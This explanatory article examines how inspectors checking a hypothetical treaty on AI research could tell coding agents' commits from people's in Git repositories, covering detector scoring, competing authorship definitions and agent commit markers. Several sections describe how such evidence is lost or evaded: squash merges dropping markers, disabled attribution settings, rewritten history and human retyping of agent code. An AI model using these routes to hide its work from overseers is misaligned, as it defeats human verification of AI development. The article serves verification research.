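# Code repository forensics: telling AI agents' research changes from human ones

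## What would an inspector look for in a code repository?

Code repository forensics is the practice of working out who made which change to a piece of software, and when, from its stored history. A recent question in the field is whether an outsider can tell a person's changes from those of a coding agent, which is a language model with tools that edits files, runs code and can record its own changes with little human input. Leading AI laboratories now have such agents write most of their code. Some researchers have proposed international limits on AI research, and somebody would have to check compliance, but no such agreement is in force. Nearly all the measurements in the field come from public repositories, and a private laboratory's repositories may differ in important ways.

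Suppose, though, that an agreement did limit research by agents. An inspector arrives at a laboratory, and the staff open the code that trains their models. The inspector notices an eleven-line change to the learning algorithm, which alters how far the model's parameters move after each batch of examples, and wants to know whether a person or an agent made it. The screen shows a name, a date, a short description and the eleven lines. To judge how far to trust this information, the inspector has to know how it got there.

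### How Git stores a change

The laboratory very probably uses Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. A Git repository is a directory of files together with its history, which is a series of recorded changes called commits. Git's documentation lists what every commit must contain: the state of all the files, the ID of the commit before it (its "parent"), an author with a time, a committer with a time, and a message. The author field names whoever supposedly wrote the change, and the committer field names whoever supposedly recorded it. In the documentation's example, both fields hold the name Maya, an e-mail address and a time, 15:17:05 on 29 September 2025 in Maya's time zone, stored as the number of seconds since the start of 1970 (1759173425). None of the required fields records whether Maya is a person.

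Git stores each commit as a snapshot of the whole repository. If a commit changes 2 files in a repository of 1,000, Git stores the 2 new versions and reuses the other 998. Git calculates the eleven lines on the inspector's screen by comparing the commit with its parent, because it doesn't store the differences between commits. If the agent took nine commits to make the change and someone later combined them into one, the comparison shows eleven lines and no trace of the nine attempts.

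Each commit also has an ID, which Git computes from the commit's contents with a cryptographic hash function. The function turns an input of any length into a short string, and even a slight change to the input gives a completely different string. A commit's contents include its parent's ID, so the commits form a chain. If commits A, B and C were made in that order and someone changes the author's name on A, then A gets a new ID. B contains A's ID, so B's ID has to change too, and then so does C's. An inspector who wrote down C's ID before the change can therefore notice that somebody has altered A, but an inspector with no earlier record cannot detect it from the IDs, because the rebuilt chain is as consistent as the original.

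A branch is a name that points to a commit, and it moves forward with each new commit. Most projects call the branch with the accepted version of the code "main". Commits never change, so when a programmer "amends" one, Git makes a new commit with the same parent and moves the branch to it. An inspector can still find the old commit for a while through the reflog, a list of the commits that each branch has pointed to. But the reflog entry exists only on the machine where the change took place, and once it expires Git may delete the old commit.

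Programmers normally work on a copy of the repository on their own machine. A push sends commits from that copy to a shared hosting server, such as GitHub or a company's internal equivalent. A force-push replaces commits already on the server. A pull request is a proposal on the server to merge a set of commits into the project. It includes a description, and others can review it.

### From an agent's edit to the main branch

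The eleven lines might have come about like this. A researcher notices that training becomes unstable and asks an agent to fix it. The agent works in a local copy, rewrites part of the learning algorithm, starts a short training run, gets a worse result and tries something else. Git has recorded none of this so far. On the fourth try the run is stable, and the agent makes a commit on a new branch. Git takes the author's name from the settings on that machine, which might hold the researcher's name, the agent's or that of a shared account. A test fails, so the agent adds two more commits, pushes all three to the server and opens a pull request.

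The change is then reviewed, though not necessarily by a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. A colleague may also approve the change. An ordinary merge keeps the three commits and typically adds a fourth with two parents, while a squash merge combines the three into one new commit and drops their separate records.

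After a squash merge, the inspector finds a single commit on the main branch, quite possibly under the researcher's name. Any surviving details of how the change was made are in the reflog on the researcher's machine, the server's record of the push and pull request, the agent's session log and the cluster's log of training runs. An inspector who receives only a copy of the repository gets none of these and has to rely on evidence in the commits, such as a line that names the agent, a telltale style or a pace that no person could keep up.

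### How to score a detector

Any method for sorting agents' commits from people's will make mistakes, and researchers describe those mistakes with several measures. For example, if agents made four of ten commits and people made six, the agent share, or fraction of commits made by agents, is 40%. A detector gives each commit a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above 0.5. The agents' commits score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the people's score 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

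The detector flags five commits, three of which agents made, so its precision is 60%. It catches three of the four agent commits, so its recall is 75%. ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. The four agent commits and six human ones form 24 pairs, and the agent commit scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

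Precision depends on the share of commits that agents made. The detector above catches 75% of agents' commits and wrongly flags a third of people's. If agents made 100 of 1,000 commits, it flags 75 of theirs and 300 human ones, for a precision of 20%. If agents made 800 of the 1,000, the same detector has a precision of 90%. A leading AI laboratory is probably closer to the second situation. With that share, flagging every commit would give 80% precision and perfect recall without distinguishing agents' commits from people's at all.

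### Where the idea of inspecting research comes from

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that such AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A limit on computation alone would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would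 need about 4 × 10²² in three years.

Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research too. It covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international body would classify such research as "controlled", which could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". To check compliance, Article IX suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment, and having the US and China place auditors inside selected organisations. The list is open-ended but does not mention code repositories. Article X adds challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. That is quick for a building but may be slow for a repository, since someone can rewrite its history in much less than a day without guards at the site noticing.

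Code gets a bigger role in a follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which catalogues 28 candidate verification mechanisms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules. Twelve of the 28 concern organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and AI-assisted code review comes first among those twelve in an informal ranking by costs and benefits. An AI would screen all production and research code and report only what bears on compliance, so that human inspectors wouldn't need to see trade secrets. Scher notes that inspectors would have to confirm that the review happens every time it should, and that the reviewing AI is competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging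 the process.

Recordkeeping with disclosure on request ranks tenth of the twelve. Organisations would keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, perhaps in a cryptographically signed ledger, and hand over some of them when inspectors ask. Scher expects companies to accept this more readily than they would accept resident auditors, but considers it weaker evidence.

All of these are proposals. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, but it says the systems for verifying that have not yet been built.

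### Who would have a repository to show

Whether inspectors can examine a repository depends on who is breaking the rules. Scher considers three kinds of violator: covert state projects, established AI organisations that generally obey the law, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. Only the established organisations would routinely have a repository to show. They are known to inspectors and would probably have to accept monitoring under an agreement. A covert state project's code would turn up only through a whistleblower, a spy or a search. Some rogue researchers might publish their work for ideological reasons, and then anyone could read it. Others could go unnoticed, because small experiments need little hardware. Scher cites a finding that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity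 than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly distinguish between checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Reading a repository helps only with declared uses, and only once inspectors have established that its code is the code that ran. None of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose relies on commit history. Three use the chips themselves or devices that monitor them, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. An inspector would need something like these layers to be confident that the laboratory's training jobs used the repository being inspected.

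### Typing the code, choosing the step, breaking the rule

If the inspector establishes that an agent wrote the eleven lines, this answers only the first of three questions that "did an agent do this research?" combines: whether an agent typed the code, whether an agent chose the research step, and whether the research was restricted, meaning that the agreement forbids it.

Anthropic's figures suggest that people still steer a good deal of the work for which agents type the code. The company says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it was merging as of May 2026. Even this internal count is inexact, since Anthropic concedes that its attribution has gaps and that the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no human wrote. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite the 80% figure alongside another from Anthropic,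 the share of research and development work that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The two percentages have different bases and dates, so one cannot be subtracted from the other.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers similar evidence. It sorts the output of OpenAI's agents into phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output, and OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities. The fraction is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model produces. Planning would account for few tokens whoever did it, since a decision to switch lines of research fits in a sentence, while the code that follows may run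 to thousands of lines.

In some projects, agents clearly do choose steps. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. In a different Anthropic test, people set a narrower goal, to make a small training program run as fast as possible, and Claude searched for ways to reach it. Commits from the two projects could look much alike. The projects differ in how much the agents decided before committing anything, and an agreement would have to define which of those decisions count as choosing the research.

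Whether the research was restricted depends on what the code does, regardless of who typed it. An expert or a reviewing AI could often tell whether the eleven lines are a new training method or a bug fix by reading them together with the results of the runs. Scher's AI-assisted code review is a tool for this, and its example is a finding that some code implements a novel training algorithm.

What an inspector looks for depends on the agreement. Article VIII bans certain subjects, so the content of the code would matter most, though authorship might help the inspector decide whom to interview. A ban on automated research would require evidence that an agent both wrote the code and chose the research step, since otherwise it would catch every researcher who dictates an idea to an agent. Chan and colleagues come close to this second kind of rule when they suggest that policymakers develop ways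 to constrain scale-ups of automated AI research, and that required reports could cover the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people, which might make agents an attractive target. That advantage shrinks if inspectors cannot tell agents' work from people's.

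## What counts as agent-authored code when people and agents edit together?

Even the narrowest question about authorship, whether an agent typed the code, has no single answer once a person has edited the agent's work. An inspector has to choose what to count, such as lines, commits or pull requests. Each choice depends on a different record, and a laboratory may keep only some of these records.

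### One file, seven answers

Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a program that prepares training data. The agent drafts 200 lines and commits them. The researcher deletes 60, rewrites another 40, adds 20 and commits the result. A second agent then reformats the file, which changes the spacing on every line, and commits that. The researcher opens a pull request and a colleague approves it.

The final file has 160 lines. The first agent wrote 100 of them, and the researcher wrote the other 60. Depending on the rule, the agents' share is anything from 0% to 100%:

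| The author is whoever... | Record needed | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|
| typed the lines | A log of every edit | 77% (200 of 260 lines) |
| wrote the lines that survive | The origin of each line, kept up to the merge | 62.5% (100 of 160 lines) |
| last changed each line | The commit history | 100% (160 of 160 lines) |
| made the commits | The author field, or a marker that names the agent | 67% (2 of 3 commits) |
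| opened the pull request | The server's record of the pull request | 0% |
| specified the change | Prompts, task descriptions or meeting notes | 0% |
| approved the change | The review record | 0% |

The typing rule credits the agent with the 60 lines that the researcher deleted, so it measures effort more than results. Git can supply this figure only because everyone committed separately. If the researcher had edited the draft before anyone committed it, Git would have no record of the deleted lines.

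The survival rule has to specify who gets credit for rewritten lines. If the researcher only renamed a variable on those 40 lines, giving the researcher all the credit seems wrong. Splitting the credit evenly would raise the agents' share from 62.5% to 75%.

Git's "blame" command, which finds the latest commit to change each line, would attribute the whole file to the second agent, which only added spaces. The command can ignore changes in spacing, but that wouldn't help if the agent had also broken long lines in two. The commit rule is just as fragile, because the agents' share drops from 67% to 0% if a squash merge leaves one commit under the researcher's name.

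A real research project shows a similar spread. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof in quantum computation theory, with a history of 2,778 commits. Language models generated all of the code, so the agents' share is 100% by the typing rule. But only 464 commits (16.7%) are under accounts named after agents. Adding the commits that list an agent as co-author brings the total to 788 (28.4%). Early in the project, agents ran on people's own machines and committed under whatever name Git was set to use there.

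Approval is weak evidence of who wrote the code, though it may matter for responsibility. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites one finding that agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the code, and another that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. For most of those pull requests, then, the approval rule could not identify a human reviewer.

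### How common is mixed work?

People and agents often work on the same change, but estimates of how often vary widely with the method. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, underwent further changes. The figure comes from *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of 567 public pull requests from February to April 2025 whose descriptions contained "Generated with Claude Code". Projects merged 475 of them, of which 261 had a single commit and 214 (45.1%) had more than one.

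Watanabe and colleagues describe the further changes as human revisions, but they counted extra commits. Claude is listed as co-author on 298 of the 873, and agents may have written some of the others without leaving a marker. Pull requests without the Claude Code label were almost as likely to have extra commits (41.5%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The count also misses corrections people made to the agent's code before the first commit. The 45.1% therefore measures how often these pull requests kept changing, and may overestimate or underestimate how often people edited them.

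Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) looked for people's edits more directly and found fewer. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, they inspected 364 merged pull requests from five agents. Reviewers had added commits to 7.7%, another 7.7% showed a feedback loop, and 79.1% showed no sign of either. The results varied widely by agent. One or the other appeared in 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot, but in only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex users may have made their corrections before opening the pull request, where outsiders couldn't see them.

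*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examines who made the substantive changes in 325 pull requests that a public dataset attributes to agents. It classifies 67.1% as the agent's work, 21.8% as mixed and 6.2% as human, with the rest unclear. Only one person did the labelling, but the result suggests that pull requests attributed to agents can contain substantive human work. None of those classified as human were attributed to Devin, an agent to which developers hand over whole tasks.

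Public repositories seldom show what happened before a commit. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examines almost 18,000 recorded sessions from developers who installed a tool that logs their conversations with agents and tracks who wrote each line. On average, agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines, but few sessions were near that average. In 25.0% of sessions people wrote all the committed code, in 41.1% agents wrote at least 99% of it, and the remaining 33.9% were mixed. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit, mostly because people decided not to keep the rest. These developers volunteered to publish their sessions, so they may not resemble the staff of an AI laboratory.

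Counting lines also misses much of what people contribute. A study by Khelifi, Ouni and Khemaja, cited by Horikawa and colleagues, classified how people intervened in agents' pull requests. Guidance, such as restricting what the agent does or enforcing a project's conventions, made up 58% of interventions, and direct code changes made up 17%. A researcher who spends an afternoon steering an agent away from bad ideas might be credited with 0% of the code under every rule that counts lines.

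*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting AI-written code, sorts code samples into human, machine, hybrid and adversarial. Hybrid samples are human code that a model has rewritten or completed, and adversarial samples come from a model prompted or trained to imitate human code. In the example above, an agent wrote the file and a person then revised it, so it fits none of the four categories. A detector's score on hybrid code would therefore be weak evidence of how well it handles such files.

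Whether code counts as agent-authored can also change after the merge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study that followed 508 agent-generated files and found that people made 83.2% of the commits to them. But in their own study, when a later pull request fixed a mistake in an agent's merged work, the same agent had opened that pull request in 69.6% of cases. Any rule based on surviving lines has to state the date when they are counted.

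### Why companies' percentages can't be compared

Companies' published percentages depend on the same choices. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is for merged code, while OpenAI's breakdown by research phase counts tokens. A company whose programmers mostly use autocompletion might count accepted characters, and one that relies on markers might count labelled commits.

For the file in the example, a company that counted accepted text would report an agent share of about 77%, if the lines were of similar length. One that counted merged lines would report 62.5%. A count of labelled commits could give 67%, or 100% if a squash merge produced a single commit with the agent's label. A token count can't readily yield a share, because it would include every abandoned attempt and has no obvious equivalent for the researcher's work.

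The denominator matters as much. Suppose the same pull request contains another 160 lines that an ordinary program generated. Counting them lowers the agents' share of merged lines from 62.5% to 31%. Because Anthropic's count includes some code of this kind, subtracting Claude's share from 100% wouldn't give people's share.

The result also depends on how the percentages are averaged. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, on average, agents made 78.8% of the commits in a merged pull request from four agents. This is a minimum, because they counted agents' unmarked commits as human. Their average gives a pull request with one commit the same weight as one with nine. If an agent made the single commit and people made the nine, the average is 50%, but the agent made only one of the ten commits, or 10%.

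The choice of unit can reverse a ranking of agents. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) counted agents' public commits and compared the results with an existing catalogue of agents' pull requests. Codex had 814,522 pull requests but only 843 identifiable commits, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. They attribute the difference to workflow, since Codex's work usually arrives through squash merges that remove its name, whereas Claude Code commits directly. If one laboratory reported pull requests and another reported commits, an inspector could easily misjudge which relied more on agents. An agreement that used such percentages would have to prescribe the formula, including how to treat edited lines and generated files, and the laboratories would have to recalculate their figures.

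### Three definitions for a treaty

**A line-count threshold.** A treaty could treat a commit as an agent's if agents wrote more than, say, half of its surviving lines. Two inspectors with the same records would then reach the same answer, which is an advantage in a dispute between governments. The exact threshold might not matter much. In about two thirds of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, agents wrote almost all or almost none of the code, so any threshold between 1% and 99% would classify those sessions the same way.

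Line counts are a poor measure of research. If the treaty restricts automated research, a researcher who works out a new training method on paper and has an agent type it would be a false positive. An agent's eleven-line change to the learning algorithm could pass unnoticed in a commit with 500 lines of human-written tests. A laboratory could also technically comply without changing its research, by having people retype agents' code or by combining that code with enough other material. An inspector would probably need the agents' session logs to detect this.

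Under one rule, **any agent involvement** makes code agent-authored. One reliable trace of an agent is enough, so nobody has to measure the agent's share or argue over whether it was 49% or 51%. This rule would suit an agreement whose parties worried that even a small contribution from an agent could speed up dangerous research.

But it would cover much human work. In the 25.0% of sessions where people wrote all the committed code, agents still helped by explaining code, finding bugs or running Git. A second agent that only fixes the spacing would also count. It is also unclear where involvement begins. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said AI had only provided autocompletion. An inspector would have to settle what happened, and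 the treaty would have to say whether autocompletion counts.

At a laboratory where agents write most of the code, nearly every change would fall under this rule. The laboratory could label everything as agent-assisted, which would be honest but would not help inspectors choose which changes to examine. It could also leave no traces of agent use, in which case researchers would usually treat the code as human. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) allows for untraced agent code by describing its comparison group as "primarily rather than exclusively" human-authored.

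Code can be attributed to **whoever decided the research step**. This definition best fits the purpose of a ban on automated research. It would cover an agent that designs a series of experiments, even if a person typed the code. It also gives proper weight to guidance, which the other two definitions leave out.

Deciding on a change is harder to define than typing it, though. In the earlier example of unstable training, the researcher chose the goal and the agent chose the method. If choosing the method makes a change agent-authored, the rule would wrongly flag a lot of routine debugging. If only the goal matters, a person could ask for "a better training algorithm" and leave everything else to agents without breaking the rule. The treaty would need worked examples at several levels of detail, and inspectors would still disagree about some cases.

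The decision rule may also be the easiest to satisfy on paper. If an agent proposed ten experiments and a person approved them all within a minute, the records would show ten human decisions. Inspectors could check how often people rejected or changed the proposals, and how long they took to decide. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back against agents in about half of all turns. A laboratory whose researchers almost never did so would deserve a closer look, although its agents might just be better.

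Despite these problems, the decision rule seems the best basis for a ban on automated research, because the other two can give the wrong answer even when the records are perfect. It requires prompts and session logs, which inspectors couldn't read for every commit. They could first check the code for changes that affect something like the learning algorithm, then request the logs only for those.

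## How do agents label their own commits, and how much do the labels miss?

Before requesting any session logs, an inspector can search the repository for commits that agents have labelled. Many coding agents add such a label, called a declared marker, by default. A program can check millions of commits for these markers without reading any code. But each agent labels commits in its own way, some barely label them, and users can change or switch off several of the labels.

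### Four kinds of marker

Khosravani and Mockus sort agents into four types by the traces they leave. Agents with a bot account are the easiest to find. OpenHands, an open-source agent, commits under a fixed name and e-mail address, so searching for that exact address finds those commits.

Other agents put text in the commit message. Claude Code can add the trailer "Co-authored-by: Claude", followed by an Anthropic e-mail address. Replit, an online service for building apps, commits code automatically with a standard message template. The author field may then hold only the user's name.

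Aider, an agent that runs in a terminal, adds a suffix to the author's name, as in "Maya (aider)". Aider has no central account to search for, so an inspector has to check the author names for the suffix. Khosravani and Mockus found 355 developers with the suffix and 25,215 commits under those names. A search for Aider's configuration file in the same data found only four projects.

Some agents leave almost nothing except a configuration file. Claude Code, for example, starts each session by reading CLAUDE.md, a text file of instructions such as how to run the tests and which coding style to follow. Codex and several other agents read a similar file called AGENTS.md. In December 2024, Copilot's instruction file was in 92,276 public projects, but Copilot had left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. A file like this shows that somebody prepared the project for an agent, but not which commits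 the agent made or whether anyone used it.

In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) also list branch names among the traces, and they show that a search for files alone would miss many projects that use agents. Of the 128,018 GitHub projects they examined, 12.08% contained an agent's files. When they included evidence from commits, their estimate of the share of projects using agents rose to between 22.20% and 28.66%.

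### Searching 180 million repositories

For their census, Khosravani and Mockus used World of Code, an archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub, GitLab and other hosts. They searched three snapshots, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026, for known e-mail addresses, phrases in messages, suffixes on names and configuration files. They also grouped copies of the same project together to avoid counting its commits twice. To find out how often the searches were wrong, they checked samples from the two later snapshots by hand, producing 495 labels:

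| Marker | Example | Correct, October 2025 | Correct, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | OpenHands' e-mail address | 100% of 92 | 100% of 92 |
| Text in the message | "Co-authored-by: Claude" | 75.0% of 80 | 90.5% of 95 |
| Name pattern | "Maya (aider)" | 78.9% of 38 | 86.8% of 38 |
| Configuration file | CLAUDE.md | Not checked | 92.0% of 50 |

For configuration files, "correct" means only that the file was meant for the agent. Among 21,078 projects with Claude configuration files, 63.6% also had commits with a Claude marker in the same snapshot. Some of the rest may have used Claude without leaving a marker, and others may never have used it.

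Some errors come from the search terms. One search for authors called "Claude" also matched people with that name. A search can also miss commits because its list of phrases is incomplete. The original search for Replit's commits in the October 2025 snapshot looked for "Generated by Replit" and found four. When Khosravani and Mockus added another trailer that Replit uses, they found 312,705.

An AI laboratory may use agents that it has never released, with markers that appear on no public list. An inspector there would need a list of every agent in use. It would be sensible to have each one make a test commit to see what marker it leaves, since the staff's description could be out of date.

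The best-known result of the census concerns Claude Code. In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for its bot account found 28,154 commits, while a search for both the account and the message markers found 850,157. An adoption study that relied on the bot account would therefore have found only 3.3% of the commits that the combined search did. Nearly all of the gain came from the message markers, which alone would have found more than 99% of the combined total, missing only the 6,183 bot-account commits that had no marker.

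Khosravani and Mockus call the combined count a lower bound because nobody knows how many commits Claude Code made without leaving a marker. A squash merge can drop the marker, a user can switch it off, and the agent might use wording that the searches don't cover. Their figures compare one search with another and don't measure what share of all Claude Code's commits the searches found.

Some of the matches are wrong, however, so the true number of Claude Code commits could be lower than the 850,157 counted. Outside Replit, 77.6% of the sampled message markers in that snapshot were correct. If the same rate applied to Claude Code, about 660,000 of the 850,157 commits would be genuine. That rate pools several agents, so Claude Code's own rate could be higher or lower. The true total could still be far above 850,157.

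### Commits and pull requests reveal different agents

Where researchers look for markers also affects which agents they find. Khosravani and Mockus compared their census with AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents made between December 2024 and July 2025. For those months, the census's commit search found Claude Code in 7,102 repositories, and AIDev had it in 1,915. AIDev missed 79% of the repositories that the commit search found. But for Codex, AIDev listed 84,704 repositories, and the commit search found only 37 of them.

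The type of work also differs between pull requests and marked commits. Khosravani and Mockus used pull request titles and commit messages to classify work by Devin, which appears often in both. New features made up 45% of the pull requests they could classify but only 21% of the commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. The two samples came from different repositories, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, an inspector who read only marked commits could think that a laboratory's agents mostly fix bugs, and miss the new features they built in pull requests.

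AIDev also includes pull requests labelled as human, for comparison with the agents' work. This label is based on the absence of an agent marker, so it can be wrong. Horikawa and colleagues cite a check of 6,618 of these pull requests, which found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0%, or about 330. The true share of agent-assisted pull requests in this group is probably higher, because the check could find only those that disclosed an agent.

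A mislabelled comparison group distorts any test of a detector. If a detector correctly flagged all 330 as agent work, the test would count 330 false alarms. A detector trained on the same labels would also learn to classify some typical agent work as human.

### Is it 40% or 5%?

Published estimates of the agent share look very inconsistent. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub found more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. GitHub counts only agents it can detect and describes the figure as a lower bound.

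Counts of commits give much lower figures. In the GitHub repositories behind the most heavily used open-source packages (reusable code that other programs depend on), 5.32% of commits had an explicit marker in July 2026, up from 0.48% in August 2025. Horikawa and colleagues found an agent share of 5.9% in their sample of well-established projects.

| Agent share | What it counts | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
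| Over 40% | Pull requests begun by a detectable agent | GitHub | September 2026 |
| 5.32% | Commits with an explicit marker | 5,682 repositories behind heavily used packages | July 2026 |
| 5.9% | Commits with a marker from one of five agents | 1,226 established projects | June 2025 to August 2026 |

Part of the gap comes from counting pull requests in one case and commits in the other. Suppose a project receives ten pull requests in a month, four of them from agents, and squash-merges each one into a single commit under the user's name with no agent marker. The agent share is 40% when measured by pull requests and 0% when measured by marked commits, and both counts are correct. GitHub's figure also includes pull requests that nobody accepted and leaves out commits that people push straight to the main branch.

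The populations differ as well. GitHub hosts many new and personal projects, and the activity totals in its report generally include private repositories, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Horikawa and colleagues chose public projects that were created before April 2020 and had at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), at least 400 commits in each of three 15-month periods, and at least one pull request from an agent they studied. They left out Codex because their rules couldn't identify its commits. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the agent commits they found. Their 5.9% also covers 15 months of rapid growth in agent use, so it would understate the share in the final month.

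An average can be misleading for the heavily used packages because a few repositories account for much of the labeling. Over the year to July 2026, more than four fifths of the active repositories had no marked commits, while ten repositories supplied 40.8% of all marked commits. Nearly all the growth came from trailers and similar notes crediting an agent with assistance. The share of commits with an agent as the author was about 0.4% at both the start and the end of the year, so a search for bot accounts would have missed the growth.

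None of these figures is a good estimate for an AI laboratory. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged code is closer to what an inspector might find, though it is measured in yet another unit.

### A label can depend on a default setting

Whether a commit has a marker often depends on a tool's settings rather than on who wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues note that Claude Code lets users replace its commit attribution with any text they like, and that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. According to Robbes and colleagues, users can disable Claude Code's traces in a file called .claude/settings.json. Projects often store such files in the repository, so an inspector may be able to see that the label was turned off.

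Defaults can change without users noticing. In March 2026, Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, gained a setting, initially off, that credits Copilot as a co-author of commits containing AI-generated code. The open-source news site It's FOSS reports that on 16 April Microsoft merged a change that switched the default to "all", the broadest option, without a release note or a message to users.

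Developers then found "Co-authored-by: Copilot" on commits for which they hadn't used Copilot. TechRadar reports that some had turned off its chat features, and that Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119. Microsoft's release notes for that version, *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026), don't mention the reversal. Horikawa and colleagues report that three consecutive releases had different defaults. An inspector comparing two months of commits could therefore see Copilot's apparent contribution rise sharply and then fall, even though the programmers hadn't changed how they worked.

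One of these false labels reached 3GPP, which develops mobile network standards. 3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* is a request to remove a Copilot trailer that VS Code had mistakenly added to a commit. Even this innocent correction changes the IDs of that commit and every later one, which could look like tampering to an inspector with an earlier list of the IDs.

A laboratory could avoid much of this confusion by fixing the settings centrally and keeping a dated record of them. Inspectors would then know which commits should have markers. Without the record, they would have to work out which version of each tool every researcher was using and how the researcher had configured it.

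### When projects require disclosure

Some open-source projects set their own disclosure rules. Under the Linux kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants, as of early 2026, contributors should add an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the agent and model. Agents must not add "Signed-off-by", the trailer with which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code, because only a person can legally do that. Gentoo, a version of Linux, instead banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, adopted a similar rule in 2025.

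Enforcement depends mostly on contributors' honesty and reviewers' suspicions. Software can reject a badly formatted trailer, but it can't tell whether a commit without one needed it. Reviewers can question the contributor or refuse the change, as the maintainer did in the dispute over the media player. That maintainer could close the pull request without proving anything, but an inspector who accused a laboratory of breaking a treaty would need better evidence.

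Some projects also use the "Assisted-by" label to thank human colleagues, so anyone searching for AI commits by this label has to check that the name after it belongs to an AI tool.

A rule can also change how reliable the labels are. Contributors have little to lose by labelling agent commits in a project that welcomes them, but anyone who breaks a project's ban on agents has a reason to remove a label that would reveal it. A treaty that restricted research by agents would create the same incentive, so the labelling rates that researchers see in public projects today may not last once labels have legal consequences. Laboratories would have less reason to hide agent work under a treaty that required labels but allowed most of that work.

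### What a label proves

If the eleven-line change has a Claude trailer, an agent was probably involved. The trailer isn't proof, since anyone can type one and an editor can add one by mistake, and it doesn't show how much the agent did. Khosravani and Mockus examined 146 commits with correct message markers and judged that people had written 7 of them (4.8%), with the agent credited only as co-author. They relied on commit messages and project addresses, without session logs, so the true number could be different. The marker is evidence that an agent touched the commit, but other evidence is needed to show that the agent chose the research step.

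A missing marker is much weaker evidence of a human author than a marker is of an agent, and its strength depends on the share of commits that agents made. Suppose agents made 100 of a public project's 1,000 commits and left markers on 90 of them. Only 10 of the 910 unmarked commits, about 1%, are by agents, so treating unmarked commits as human is nearly always right. At a laboratory where agents made 800 of 1,000 commits and also marked 90% of them, agents made 80 of the 280 unmarked commits, or 29%. If they marked only half of their commits, they made 67% of the unmarked ones.

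An inspector can't calculate what share of the unmarked commits agents made without knowing how often the laboratory's agents leave markers, but could estimate it from a sample. The inspector would pick, say, 100 unmarked commits at random and ask for the session logs and other records behind them. If the records show that agents made 30, agents probably made roughly 30% of all the unmarked commits. The estimate depends on how complete the records are, because a commit with no session log might be the work of a person or of an agent whose log nobody kept.

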